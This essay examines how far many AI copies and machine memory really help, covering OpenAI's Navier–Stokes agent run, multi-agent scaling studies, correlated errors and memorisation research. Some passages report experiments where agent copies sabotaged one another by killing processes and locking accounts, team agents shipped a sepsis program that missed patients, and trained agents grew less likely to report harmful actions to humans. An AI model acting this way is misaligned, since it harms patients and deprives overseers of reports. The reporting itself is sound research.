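Here ρ is the correlation between the errors of any two copies, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. If ρ is only 0.1, then 10,000 copies, or even a million, are equivalent to about ten independent ones. If each copy is right 60% of the time, the majority of 10,000 independent copies is almost certainly right, but the majority of eleven is right only about 75% of the time. If each copy is usually wrong, taking a majority vote makes a wrong answer more likely.

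The third calculation applies Amdahl's law to copies instead of processors. If 5% of a job has to happen in sequence, no number of copies can finish it more than 20 times as fast as one copy. Nineteen copies finish it ten times as fast, and adding ten thousand more raises that to just under 20 times.

### The Navier–Stokes run

The most famous case of many copies working on one problem is the Navier–Stokes proof that OpenAI published on 8 September 2026. For about 90 years, nobody knew whether the equations allow a smooth flow to break down, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time. The question was one of the seven $1 million Millennium Prize Problems. OpenAI's agents proved that a fluid that starts at rest can break down in this way even if the force that sets it moving is smooth.

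According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company started the agents on 1 September, after hearing rumours that someone had solved two of the Millennium problems. The agents ran on an internal model still in training. They could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and send messages within their own group. Different groups got different versions of the problem, so some tried to prove that the flow always stays smooth and others that it can break down.

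OpenAI had also included some problems it considered easier, including one about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. Nearly 100 agents worked on it together for about 50 hours and proved that such a fluid can break down with no outside force. This surprised the researchers, who then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. They switched the agents to a further trained version of the model when it became available. They also used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others.

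A group of about 10,000 concurrent agents found the proof on 5 September, 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to write it in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

The agents sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens while solving Navier–Stokes. If 10,000 agents did all of this, each sent 270 messages and wrote 13 million tokens, or about 48,000 tokens for every message, so they spent most of their effort on their own work. Each would have written about 41 tokens a second, an ordinary speed for a model in 2026. At that speed, one copy would have needed about a hundred years to write as much.

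Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI put the cost of the computation at several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. Willison calculates that the 300 billion tokens the agents wrote across all the problems would have cost $15 million at Astra's public prices.

It's hard to tell how much the number of agents mattered, because OpenAI didn't report having one agent, or a hundred, try the same problem with the same budget. The model was also exceptionally strong, with benchmark results that OpenAI describes as unprecedented, and a weaker model might have failed even with a million copies. People also steered the groups by deciding which problem deserved more agents and which ideas to pass on.

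Quanta Magazine reports that OpenAI's project relied heavily on earlier work by the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had developed a way to build a flow that breaks down. They combined an infinite sequence of layers, each well behaved by itself, but the combined flow needed a force that wasn't smooth enough for the prize problem. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic also relied heavily on this work. Using a variety of AI models, they made slow progress for most of a year, but had a computer-checked proof of a related Euler result by 22 August. Their much smaller effort got fairly close, though it took far longer and didn't solve Navier–Stokes.

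### One agent with the same budget

A fairer test gives a single agent as much computation as the whole team. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, did this for 260 combinations of model, task and type of team, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They matched the total number of steps between single agents and teams, so a single agent could take more than any one team member. In some teams, the agents worked separately and a program joined their results. In others, the agents answered to a coordinator, discussed the problem among themselves, or did both.

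The results depended greatly on the task. On a test of entry-level financial analyst work, a single agent scored 34.9% on average and a team with a coordinator scored 63.1%, an improvement of about 81%. The single agent had to search news and company filings one after another and ran out of steps before it had covered enough, whereas a team could search in parallel. The bank should therefore probably use several copies even for one company.

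In a planning task set in the game Minecraft, a single agent scored 56.8%, while the different types of team scored between 17.0% and 34.6%. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and made the wall, all in three turns. A team with a coordinator split the job among three agents, one each for the recipe, the inventory and the crafting, although every agent could already see the inventory. The team then used up its steps on messages about the job.

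Teams made little difference on most of the other tasks. The best type of team improved web research by 9% and office tasks by 6%, and every type did slightly worse than one agent at fixing software. Kim and colleagues also found that extra agents tended to lower the score once a single agent could solve more than about 45% of a task. Even so, teams may stay useful as models improve, because people will also give better models harder tasks, such as Navier–Stokes, on which a single copy again mostly fails.

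In the study, agents that worked separately had an "error amplification" of 17.2, against 4.4 for teams with a coordinator. These figures are easy to misread, because they are estimates of the extra computation that coordination failures caused. The share of tasks that failed rose much less, to between 1.1 and 1.3 times that of a single agent.

Kim and colleagues built teams from models trained to work alone. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) instead trained a model to work in an organisation. One copy acts as chief executive and hires up to eight specialists with the same weights, and they all share files and a message board. In training, every agent got the same credit for the group's result. The trained organisation scored 39.0% on a set of difficult mathematical proofs, compared with 23.8% for the same model working alone. It beat the lone model on 12 of 16 tests, but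 the average improvement was only 3.6 percentage points, and there was none on coding.

Most of this gain came from extra thinking. When Zarov and colleagues let a single agent write as many tokens as the whole organisation, it achieved about four fifths of the gain. Eight copies that worked separately, with a selector to pick the best answer, scored about as well as the organisation. But the organisation reached similar scores faster. Its running time, which was calculated rather than measured, was about a third of the single agent's and just over half that of the eight separate copies.

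The same set-up lowered the scores of two models without this training, again on 12 of 16 tests each. The trained agents increasingly appointed team leaders and reviewed each other's work. Working together therefore seems to be partly a learned skill, so tests of untrained teams may underestimate what copies could do.

A budget-matched test can also be too strict when time is limited. A bank with enough hardware to run a thousand copies can't use all of it to make one copy think a thousand times faster. If the bank needs an answer by Friday, a large team may finish work that a single copy would have barely started by then.

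### Searches that can be checked

Finding weaknesses in software suits a large group unusually well, because there are many places to look and another agent can check each claim. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which 45 agents searched 15 open-source projects. They shared a forum and reviewed each other's findings, and a separate agent decided which were valid and new. The group found 266 vulnerabilities and wrote 27 million tokens. Agents that worked separately, each on an assigned part of the code, found 21 and wrote 6.5 million tokens.

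The group found about three times as many vulnerabilities per token as the separate agents, but roughly half of its discoveries were outside the core code, where the separate agents had to stay. Within that code, the two methods were about equally efficient. They found mostly different vulnerabilities, with only 12 in common. The group's main advantage seems to have been its freedom to search where it was easiest, although its members also built tools and specialised in particular kinds of weakness.

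Copies can also build something large if they have a clear target. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes 16 agents that wrote a compiler, a program that translates other programs into a form the computer can run. The compiler was 100,000 lines long and could compile Linux, an operating system, on three types of processor. The project took almost 2,000 sessions and cost $20,000. This doesn't necessarily contradict the lack of improvement on coding in Avalon-M1, since Carlini's agents worked on a far larger job and he was testing what a team could do at all.

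### Copies that think alike

The calculation at the start, in which 1,000 attempts raised a 0.1% chance to 63%, assumed that the attempts were independent. Copies might instead all solve the same one problem in a thousand and always fail on the others. A thousand attempts would then have the same 0.1% chance of solving a randomly chosen problem as a single attempt.

Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, measured how much agreement grows when copies confer. The title refers to the finding that people who pull on something together each pull less hard than they would alone. They assume that the correlation between the agents in a team of N follows

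ρ = c · N^(−β)

and put this into Kish's formula, which gives

N_eff / N = 1 / (1 + c(N − 1)N^(−β))

The number c describes how alike the agents are, and β describes how quickly the correlation between them falls as the team grows. If β is 0, the correlation stays constant, and a team of any size is equivalent to at most 1/c independent agents. If β is between 0 and 1, each extra agent still adds something, but less than the one before. The team's effective size grows in proportion to its real size only if β is at least 1.

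Researchers tested teams of up to 30 agents, mostly copies of small models that anyone can download. Each agent answered a question alone, then revised its answer twice after seeing everyone else's. However many agents took part, the fitted limit was about 1.2 effective agents on two sets of multiple-choice questions and about 1.8 on a set of mathematical word problems. When the agents didn't see each other's answers, 30 of them were equivalent to about six effective agents on the word problems. If that pattern continued far beyond the sizes tested, 10,000 copies would be equivalent to about 30.

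Debate added little to what agents gained by reconsidering their answers. Some agents saw only their own previous answer again, and others saw answers to unrelated questions. Reconsidering alone raised accuracy by up to 18 percentage points, and accuracy with debate was always within three points of that. Bertalanič and Fortuna also derive that, once agents mostly agree, the effect of debate depends on the number of colleagues each agent hears from times the number of rounds, so two rounds with ten colleagues should produce about as much conformity as ten rounds with two.

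The effective numbers sound worse than they are, because they measure how varied the answers are, not whether they are right. A team that always agreed on the right answer would count as one agent. But when Bertalanič and Fortuna checked whether the answers were right, they found that the copies' errors were also correlated and that every set of conditions had a fixed limit. Of the remedies they tried, only mixing different models raised that limit. If this is right, a bank that wants a second opinion should probably buy it from another developer.

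Larger models also behave alike. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 30 agents started work on a game at the same moment, and 18 of them gave their branch of the code the same name. In another, the agents all flooded a shared system for running jobs with requests, and in one run it accepted 117 out of 2.4 million. In a human office, the occasional employee would do something this unhelpful, but usually not everyone at once. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more, since they will have different contexts and won't all be the same model.

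OpenAI had some protection against this problem on Navier–Stokes, because it gave groups different versions of the question and encouraged different approaches.

### The cost of working together

Very large teams can't work by having everyone talk to everyone. A team of ten has 45 pairs of members, and a team of 10,000 has almost 50 million. If each of the 2.7 million messages on Navier–Stokes went to one agent, at least 94% of the pairs never exchanged a message.

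In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) had between 1 and 32 agents build web applications. The title refers to Fred Brooks's book on software projects, which argues that adding people to a late project makes it later. Token use per agent fell until the team had about eight agents and then rose, so beyond that point total use grew faster than the team. They treat eight as the most efficient size, but tokens per agent is an odd measure of efficiency because an agent can use few tokens by doing little. It also doesn't measure the applications' quality.

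Larger groups also had trouble combining their work. Anthropic asked teams of 10 to 80 agents to build a fantasy game in 12 hours. With two older models, larger teams got a smaller share of their changes into the finished game, often because the changes conflicted. Most newer models avoided conflicts by rarely editing each other's files. Only the newest, Claude Sonnet 5, shared a lot of code and still merged most of it. All the games were bad, whether or not the team had a chief executive.

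Splitting information among agents can also lead to worse decisions. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts that all four knew favoured the wrong option, but each agent also had private facts that together pointed to the right one. One agent with all the facts almost always chose correctly. Groups running Claude Mythos 5 were right about 85% of the time, but groups running the other models were right only 17% to 36% of the time, worse than tossing a coin. Human groups make the same mistake because they mostly discuss what everybody already knows. The bank can avoid the problem by giving all the facts to a single copy, if they fit into one context window.

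Copies don't automatically share a goal either, although Sotala and Bostrom both listed shared goals among the advantages of digital minds. Anthropic told three copies of the same model to convert one program, each into a different programming language. None knew about the others at first. They soon took each other for saboteurs and began shutting down each other's processes and locking each other's accounts. With Mythos 5, 98% of the runs ended in a truce, but with two older models most ended by force or were never settled. The copies had identical weights, so the conflict came from their instructions.

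### When nobody is responsible

Copies that share a goal can still neglect it if each one sees only its own part of the job. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared teams with single agents on 12 tasks and found that a team of well-behaved agents can achieve more than one agent but act less ethically. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) then investigated why.

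In one of their tasks, the agents had to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, and the agents were told that a missed case was fatal. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient at $1,000 or less. Catching that many cases cost over $1,400 per patient, so the agents had to choose between catching enough cases and staying within budget.

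A single agent wrote some of the programs, and a team wrote the others, with a project manager dividing the job among eight programmers. With the more capable models, the team's programs caught far fewer cases than the single agent's. The drop was 59 percentage points with Claude Mythos Preview and about 35 with two versions of Claude Opus, but only 1 and 5 points with two less capable models. The pattern didn't hold in a second task, writing a program that recommends news articles, where Mythos Preview had the smallest drop. A model's behaviour alone or in one team therefore doesn't reliably predict its behaviour in another team.

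Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the difference on the sepsis task to diffusion of responsibility, which psychologists have observed in emergencies when each bystander leaves it to someone else to help. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program on real records, less likely to notice that it was missing patients, and less likely to fix it when they did notice. Across all the models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams. The gap was only about 4 points, and no longer statistically significant, among runs that matched on whether any agent tested the program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it.

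This sort of comparison can't prove that diffusion of responsibility caused the gap, but the attempts to close it support that explanation. Making one programmer responsible for the safety of the whole program, with permission to change anyone's code, raised the score by 26 points on average. Adding a written safety specification brought the gain to 32 points. A group chat and several kinds of mutual review didn't reliably help. Diffusion of responsibility explained the gap less well on the news task, and all the models came from Anthropic, so the explanation may not apply to other tasks or models.

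The agents' behaviour is understandable, because developers train models to follow instructions and not to interfere in things outside their assignment. A programmer agent told to write one module wrote that module and did nothing else. Training for teamwork might not fix this. As Avalon-M1's training went on, its agents kept refusing to take part in harmful actions, but in two of three test scenarios they became less likely to report those actions to humans. Zarov and colleagues suspect this happened because training never rewarded reporting.

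### Which tasks suit many copies

How much extra copies help depends mainly on whether the work can be divided, whether someone can check the result, and whether the copies try different things.

| Kind of task | What extra copies add | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Many separate jobs | Output in proportion to their number | Valuing ten thousand companies |
| A search with a reliable check | A great deal, if they try different approaches | Finding weaknesses in software |
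| Research that splits into parts | Better coverage and earlier results, even from a few copies | Reading the news and filings on one company |
| A judgement that nobody can check | Little, because they share errors | Predicting a bankruptcy |
| A chain of steps | Nothing, or a worse result if messages use up the budget | Planning in Minecraft |
| A system whose parts have to work safely together | Possible harm, unless one agent is responsible for the whole | The sepsis program |

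Most large projects include some work that can be divided among copies and some that can't. If a bank is considering a loan to a shipping company, a thousand copies could search the company's contracts for hidden debts, and others could check whatever they found. But the decision depends on all the findings together, so giving them to one copy, or to a few copies of different models, is probably better than holding a vote among the thousand.

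Running more copies might therefore be enough for AGI to pass Genewein and colleagues' threshold for superintelligence in some fields but not in others. The copies could plausibly pass it in mathematics, where a computer can check the proofs, long before they could in fields where the only way to check an answer is to wait for the outcome.

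## Whether AI memory is perfect

A perfect memory would help a single copy of an AI as much as it would help a large group of copies. People often assume that AI has a perfect memory because it runs on a computer. This assumption combines four claims: that an AI stores information exactly, that it can reliably recall what it has stored, that it learns from experience, and that it can pass on what it has learned. The evidence is much better for some of these claims than for others.

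### Storage in files and in weights

Computers store files exactly. A bank's contracts, a government's phone records or the saved state of a paused copy of an AI will be the same in ten years if someone maintains the disks.

Every document in the training data adjusts the same weights in a model, so the knowledge in them is a compressed mixture of general patterns, such as grammar, and particular details, such as the capital of Peru.

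Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured how much information a model can store. They trained small models on random sequences, which contain no patterns, so a model could predict them only by memorising them. Each sequence had 64 tokens, and each token was chosen from 2,048 possibilities, which is 11 bits per token and 704 bits per sequence. If a trained model could be used to compress a sequence to 100 bits, the model had memorised the other 604. As the researchers added sequences, the total a model memorised rose to a limit of about 3.6 bits per weight. One model with 6.86 million weights stored about 25 million bits, equivalent to roughly 36,000 sequences.

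At that rate, a model with a trillion weights could store

10^12 × 3.6 bits = 3.6 × 10^12 bits ≈ 450 gigabytes

This is an extrapolation, because the largest model in the experiment had 20 million weights, 50,000 times fewer than Kimi K2.6's trillion. The rate also depends on what the model memorises and how researchers measure it. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites estimates of 2 to 4 bits per weight, which would give 250 to 500 gigabytes. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found only about 0.8 bits per weight for models that memorised random labels, which would give 100 gigabytes. A model can't store more than the size of its own file, which is 500 gigabytes for Kimi K2.6.

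Even 450 gigabytes is much less than the text a large model trains on. Twenty trillion tokens are about 15 trillion words, and at Lawrence's 12 bits a word they contain about 22,500 gigabytes. The model could store about 2% of that. The real share might be several times higher, because a model doesn't need to store words it can predict from the words around them. But it still couldn't store everything.

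Morris and colleagues found that models trained on ordinary text memorise individual passages until their storage is full, and then start to rely on patterns that apply to many passages. A model with unlimited storage might have learned fewer of these patterns. Lawrence makes a similar argument about people, that they developed abstractions because they can say so little, though their limit is speech rather than storage.

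Language models can reproduce some passages from their training text almost word for word. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 models on 200 books. They gave a model 50 tokens from a book and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. They counted a passage as memorised if the probability was at least 0.1%. The threshold is low because all 50 tokens must match. Even a model that gave each correct token a 90% probability would produce all 50 only about 0.5% of the time.

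Most of the models had not memorised most of the books. But Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta model with 70 billion weights, had memorised nearly all of *1984* and the first Harry Potter novel. It reproduced the whole Harry Potter book almost exactly when given only the opening words of the first chapter.

Repetition in the training data, and not capacity alone, seems to determine which books a model memorises. At 3.6 bits per weight, Llama 3.1 70B could hold about 200,000 novels of 100,000 words if it stored nothing else, but it has to store a great deal else. Ma, Domingo and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization*, recovered *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* from its first 500 tokens with a model of the same family. They could recover more of a book if it was popular, probably because popular books appear many times in the training data. Similarly, *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language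 models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) reports that the models tested had memorised *The Great Gatsby* much better than Virginia Woolf's *Orlando*, which they had barely memorised.

A bank should not expect its AI analyst to recall a small company's accounts exactly just because they were in the training data. If the accounts appeared there only once, the model may retain only a rough version of them, so the bank needs to give it a copy.

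### Recall from a long context

When the bank does give the file to a copy of the AI, the exact text goes into the context window. The copy then has to find the right passage and use it correctly.

AI models have become much better at finding a passage in a long text. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports results on a test that hides eight very similar requests in a long conversation and asks the model to reproduce the answer to one of them. Astra scored 100% on conversations of about 256,000 to 512,000 tokens, and 96.3% on those of up to a million tokens, or around 750,000 words. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 91.5% and 73.8%. *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) says the best models have largely saturated RULER, the standard test of long contexts, meaning they score too high for the test to distinguish between them. They have not yet saturated OOLONG, according to the same paper,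 which describes it as a test where a model has to combine information from all over a document.

The length at which a model starts to fail depends on what it has to do with the text. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) gave the same small model, Qwen3-8B, three tasks:

- It found a fact at a fixed position every time, even with 28,000 tokens of text.
- It picked out the most common words in 90% of trials at 28,000 tokens.
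- It followed a value through six steps, as in "B equals A, C equals B", in only about 30% of trials at 16,000 tokens.

Larger models have the same trouble with longer chains. *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026) tested whether eight models could tell if a conclusion followed from a set of facts and rules. All were almost perfect when the answer took a few steps, but most got much worse after about ten, and several approached 50%, the score expected from guessing. GPT-5.5 did well up to 16 steps and declined at 20 to 22. The texts were well within the models' context windows, but they got longer as the number of steps rose, so the test can't fully separate trouble with long texts from trouble with long arguments. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) found a similar drop at 128,000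 tokens and above, where leading models did well on some tasks but not on harder versions of them.

The position of a fact in a text can also affect a model's accuracy. *General Decision Models* (2026) tested three models with up to 16,000 tokens of text, and all three were least accurate when the relevant sentence was near the middle. The accuracy of one of them, Jev, which chooses from a fixed set of answers, also fell from 93.5% on texts of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens to 74.5% on texts of around 20,000.

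None of these four studies included Astra. Its near-perfect retrieval suggests that it would do better, but retrieval scores can't show how much better. Genewein and colleagues count a large working memory as an advantage, which would let a copy compare a clause on page 12 of a contract with one on page 900. That advantage is fairly secure when the question names both clauses, but less so when the copy has to work out which of a thousand clauses conflict.

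People are far worse than AI at holding text in mind. Psychologists usually estimate that working memory holds about four items at once. An item can be a familiar idea, so an experienced analyst may hold "the company is refinancing its debt" as one item where a beginner needs several. Even so, nobody can keep a 900-page contract in mind, so a lawyer comparing two clauses has to turn the pages.

Human long-term memory also reconstructs events instead of replaying them. The psychologist Frederic Bartlett showed this in 1932 by asking English readers to retell a Native American story. They changed unfamiliar details into familiar ones, so that canoes became boats. In a 1974 experiment by Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer, people watched a film of a car crash. Some were then asked how fast the cars were going when they "smashed into" each other, and others were asked how fast they were going when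 they "hit" each other. A week later, the "smashed into" group was more than twice as likely as the "hit" group to remember broken glass, although the film showed none.

A leading question may sway a model's answer too, but it doesn't alter the text in the context window, and a second copy of the model can check the answer against that text. Recall from the weights is much more like human memory. A model asked about something it only half remembers will often produce a plausible reconstruction, which researchers call a hallucination. For example, it might explain how Napoleon won a campaign in South Africa, although he never fought there.

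### Learning on the job

Inference doesn't change a model's weights, so an AI analyst that finds out in March that a client reports its debts in an odd way won't know this in June unless it is stored outside the weights.

GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero on long-term memory storage in *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025). The paper divides general intelligence into ten abilities worth 10% each, based on a theory of human intelligence, and scores OpenAI's models on tests adapted from those that psychologists give to people. GPT-4 scored 27% in total and GPT-5 scored 57%. The memory storage tests included remembering the ending of a draft novel from the day before and applying a new balance sheet format that someone had explained earlier in the week. Both models scored 4% out of a possible 10% for retrieving what they already knew, because they produced ideas and words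 fairly well but hallucinated too often.

Hendrycks and colleagues compared the lack of storage to amnesia and argued that it would seriously limit even a system that scored 90% overall. They thought developers were hiding the problem by putting ever more text into the context window. They expected this to fail on work that builds up over days or weeks, because long contexts take a lot of computation and overload the model's attention.

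Developers could instead keep training the model on whatever it encounters at work. One obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites older knowledge held in the same weights. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of machine learning through trial and error, calls this problem "totally curable" in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, though he has co-founded a company to build AI that keeps learning. Thousands of copies can run on the same chips only while they share one set of weights, so a separately trained model for each client would be much more expensive to run. Using a small add-on to the weights for each client would reduce this cost. Developers would also have to keep testing the model as it changed.

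Most systems therefore leave the weights alone and store lessons as text. The simplest method keeps the whole history in the context window. Others have the model write notes, or save material in a database and search it when a similar job comes up. *Learning on the Job* (2026) found that agents with fixed weights could learn from the feedback they received during ordinary work if they stored it. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) argues that continual learning doesn't strictly require new weights, and proposes that agents improve how they manage their memories as well as adding to them. But it also says that current agents "cannot reliably improve from experience over long deployments".

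*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such methods help. In one of its six tasks, an AI answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews. The database has obscure labels and lists some prices in cents and others in dollars. A system that remembers these quirks can answer later questions with fewer searches. Halfway through, the database changes, so some of what the system has learned becomes wrong.

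They ran each system both with and without memory of the earlier questions, and calculated

gain = (score with memory − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

If a system scores 40 out of 100 without memory and 55 with it, its gain is 15 of the 60 points it could have gained, or 25%. Measuring gain this way prevents a model from looking like a good learner merely because it was already good at the task.

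The best average gain was 25.4%, from Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full history in the context window. The same model gained 18.2% using its own notes. With GPT-5.4, Mem0, a system that selects memories and retrieves the relevant ones, did as well as the full history, at about 20%. But using notes produced a gain of only 7.8%, and another memory system produced 8.6% while costing more than three times as much as the full history. Systems often drew general lessons from a few cases or kept an early mistaken belief after feedback had contradicted it. On a task about disease studies, the best system learned almost nothing.

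These results probably favour the full history, because each task contained only tens of problems, while a year of an analyst's work would not fit in the context window. Asawa and colleagues also didn't test methods that change the weights, and the models they tested are older than Astra.

Stored lessons can also do harm. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) warns that when a programming agent uses a shared memory, a rule it learned from one kind of bug can end up in its instructions for a different kind. Similarly, an analyst program that learned to treat one shipping company's forecasts as unreliable might start treating every shipping company's forecasts that way. People overgeneralise too, but a bank that uses such a program can at least read its notes and delete the bad rule.

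### GPT-6 Astra with and without its earlier reasoning

A result from September 2026 shows how much short-term memory can matter. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple but unfamiliar computer games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the AI model GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up and 99.9% in one that kept its reasoning between requests.

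Astra had the same weights in both set-ups. In the standard set-up, it kept only the notes it chose to write. It developed a shorthand for them, in which "extend8 to3" recorded a planned move of one of the game's mechanisms. In the other set-up, it also kept the private reasoning that led to each move.

But the set-ups also differed in how they handled long conversations. The one that kept the reasoning used a process called compaction to summarise the conversation when it grew too long. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the standard set-up it had examined in July dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters, so the model lost its early moves as well as its reasoning. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction for GPT-5.6 Sol, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to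 38.3%. Because OpenAI changed both settings, the increase doesn't show how much each contributed.

The two famous scores also come from different levels of reasoning effort, which controls how much the model thinks. ARC Prize's full results allow a fairer comparison:

| Reasoning effort | Standard set-up | Reasoning kept, with compaction |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
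| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

At the same level of effort, the difference ranged from 36 to 81 percentage points. Extra thinking helped a lot when the model repeatedly lost its earlier reasoning, presumably because it had to work out the game again, but it hardly helped when the model kept that reasoning. Across the games that Astra solved in both set-ups, it also used 49% fewer tokens when it kept its reasoning.

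ARC Prize still thinks that a future AGI should be able to succeed in the standard set-up, which leaves the model to decide what to write down. OpenAI replies that people use its models in the other set-up. OpenAI seems to be right when Astra is being compared with a human player, because nobody makes a human player forget her reasoning after every move. The standard score may better predict performance on very long jobs, in which a model has to rely on notes because its full reasoning no longer fits in its context window.

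The 99.9% result is strong evidence that Astra can learn something new within a single session. When its reasoning was retained and it ran at maximum effort, it needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. The result isn't evidence of continual learning, because playing didn't change Astra's weights. A new copy would have to work out the same game from scratch unless someone gave it the record of the earlier play.

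OpenAI has since tried to reduce how much information Astra loses during long jobs. Each round of compaction can leave out details, such as why an attempted repair failed. So in Codex, Astra can keep notes that carry over when its context window fills, and search the earlier windows for anything the notes missed. This combines exact storage with good retrieval, and may be enough for many office jobs. But the search only helps if something prompts the copy to run it, whereas an experienced analyst often notices a problem without trying to remember anything.

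### Passing on what was learned

Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks won him a Nobel Prize, thinks that digital minds have a decisive advantage over people in sharing what they learn. His argument, which Hinton (2023), in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, summarises, starts from the fact that many computers can run exactly the same model. Each copy can look at different data and work out how its weights should change. The copies then average their changes, and every copy applies the result:

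new weights = old weights + (change from copy 1 + … + change from copy N) / N

All N copies then have the same weights again, and each has benefited from data that it never saw. People can't do this because no two brains have the same connections. A teacher can't copy her connection strengths into a student's brain, so she has to explain what she knows, and the student has to adjust his own connections until he can give similar answers.

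Copies of an AI model can share information far faster than people can by talking. In CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, Hinton estimates that copies with a trillion connections exchange around a trillion bits each time they share. Jason vs the Noise's *Insight / signal* (2026) gives his estimate for speech as roughly 100 bits per sentence. At five seconds a sentence, a person would need about 1,600 years of non-stop talking to convey a trillion bits. A fast data-centre link that carries 100 billion bits a second could send the same amount in ten seconds. In practice, a copy might send 16 bits for each connection, which would take nearly three minutes.

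This comparison exaggerates the difference in useful knowledge. Much of a weight update may be noise or may repeat what other copies have found. A few bits can also convey a great deal to someone with the right background, as in Lawrence's story of the kettle.

Hinton cites how much chatbots know as evidence that sharing works. In an interview excerpt on Digital Scholarship, he says that the biggest chatbots had about a trillion connections and a human brain has about 100 trillion, yet the chatbots know far more. But they also need far more material. Someone who heard 160 words a minute for 16 hours a day would hear about a billion words in 20 years, and a model that trains on 15 trillion words gets more than 10,000 times as many. Sharing lets a model learn from more text than any person could read, but it doesn't make the model learn more from each page.

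Developers already use Hinton's method, but mainly during training. Many groups of chips hold the same weights, process different parts of the data, and average their calculated changes to the weights before continuing. Doing this at almost every step keeps the copies from drifting apart. Google has also improved its phone keyboard by letting phones train small models on what their owners type and averaging the changes. The copies of a large language model that serve customers usually have fixed weights, so they have no changes to average. They can share notes and files, and the developer can train the next version on records of their work.

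Averaging gets less reliable as copies diverge. Suppose two copies of a small network have trained separately for a long time, and one now uses its first unit for oil prices and its second for interest rates, while the other does the reverse. Both networks may work well, but in their average, each unit responds to a blend of oil prices and interest rates. Brendan McMahan and colleagues at Google demonstrated the problem in 2017 with small networks that recognised handwritten digits. The average of two networks trained on different examples did better than either network if they had started from the same random weights, but much worse than both if they had started from different ones.

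Copies of one model start from the same weights, so they can train separately for a while and still combine well. But if a thousand copies work as analysts and each learns from a different client for a year, their weights might diverge too much to combine, and their lessons might conflict. If one client wants cautious forecasts and another wants bold ones, an average would suit neither. Clients may also object if a bank uses what it learned from their private accounts to train a model that works for their competitors. Frequent averaging also keeps the copies alike, which makes a second opinion from another copy less useful.

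Sharing knowledge as text avoids some of these problems. *Learning on the Job* found that feedback stored by one model remained useful when given to a different model, and that this worked in both directions. Two models with different designs can't average their weights, but they can read each other's notes. Human colleagues share knowledge in much the same way, though they read far more slowly.

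## What processing data at scale makes possible

People have kept exact records in writing for about five thousand years, and printing has made copies cheap for more than five hundred. So if many copies of a human-level AI would have capabilities that no earlier technology had, their ability to store and copy information well can't be the only reason.

Ordinary software can apply the same rule to huge amounts of data. A bank's database can list every loan above $1 million in seconds, and a search engine can find a word in billions of pages. But someone first has to turn the question into a rule. Suppose the bank wants to know which of its 200,000 loan contracts would let the borrower delay repayment during a pandemic. A search for "pandemic" misses contracts that mention only "events beyond the borrower's control", and it finds others that mention pandemics in order to exclude them. A lawyer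 could judge each contract correctly but can't read 200,000 of them. Copies of an AI could read them all with the same question in mind.

| Technology | Exact storage | Cheap copying | Large scale | General judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing by hand | Yes | No | No | No |
| Printing | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Databases | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Search engines | Yes | Yes | Yes | Very little |
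| Ordinary software | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, only rules that people wrote |
| A large human staff | No | No | Only slowly | Yes |
| Many copies of a human-level AI | Yes, in files | Yes | Yes, if there is enough hardware | Yes |

Spam filters are a partial exception, since they judge every email. But each filter is built for one question, and its developers need many labelled examples to train it. With a general model, anyone can write a new question in a sentence and have every item judged on it the same day.

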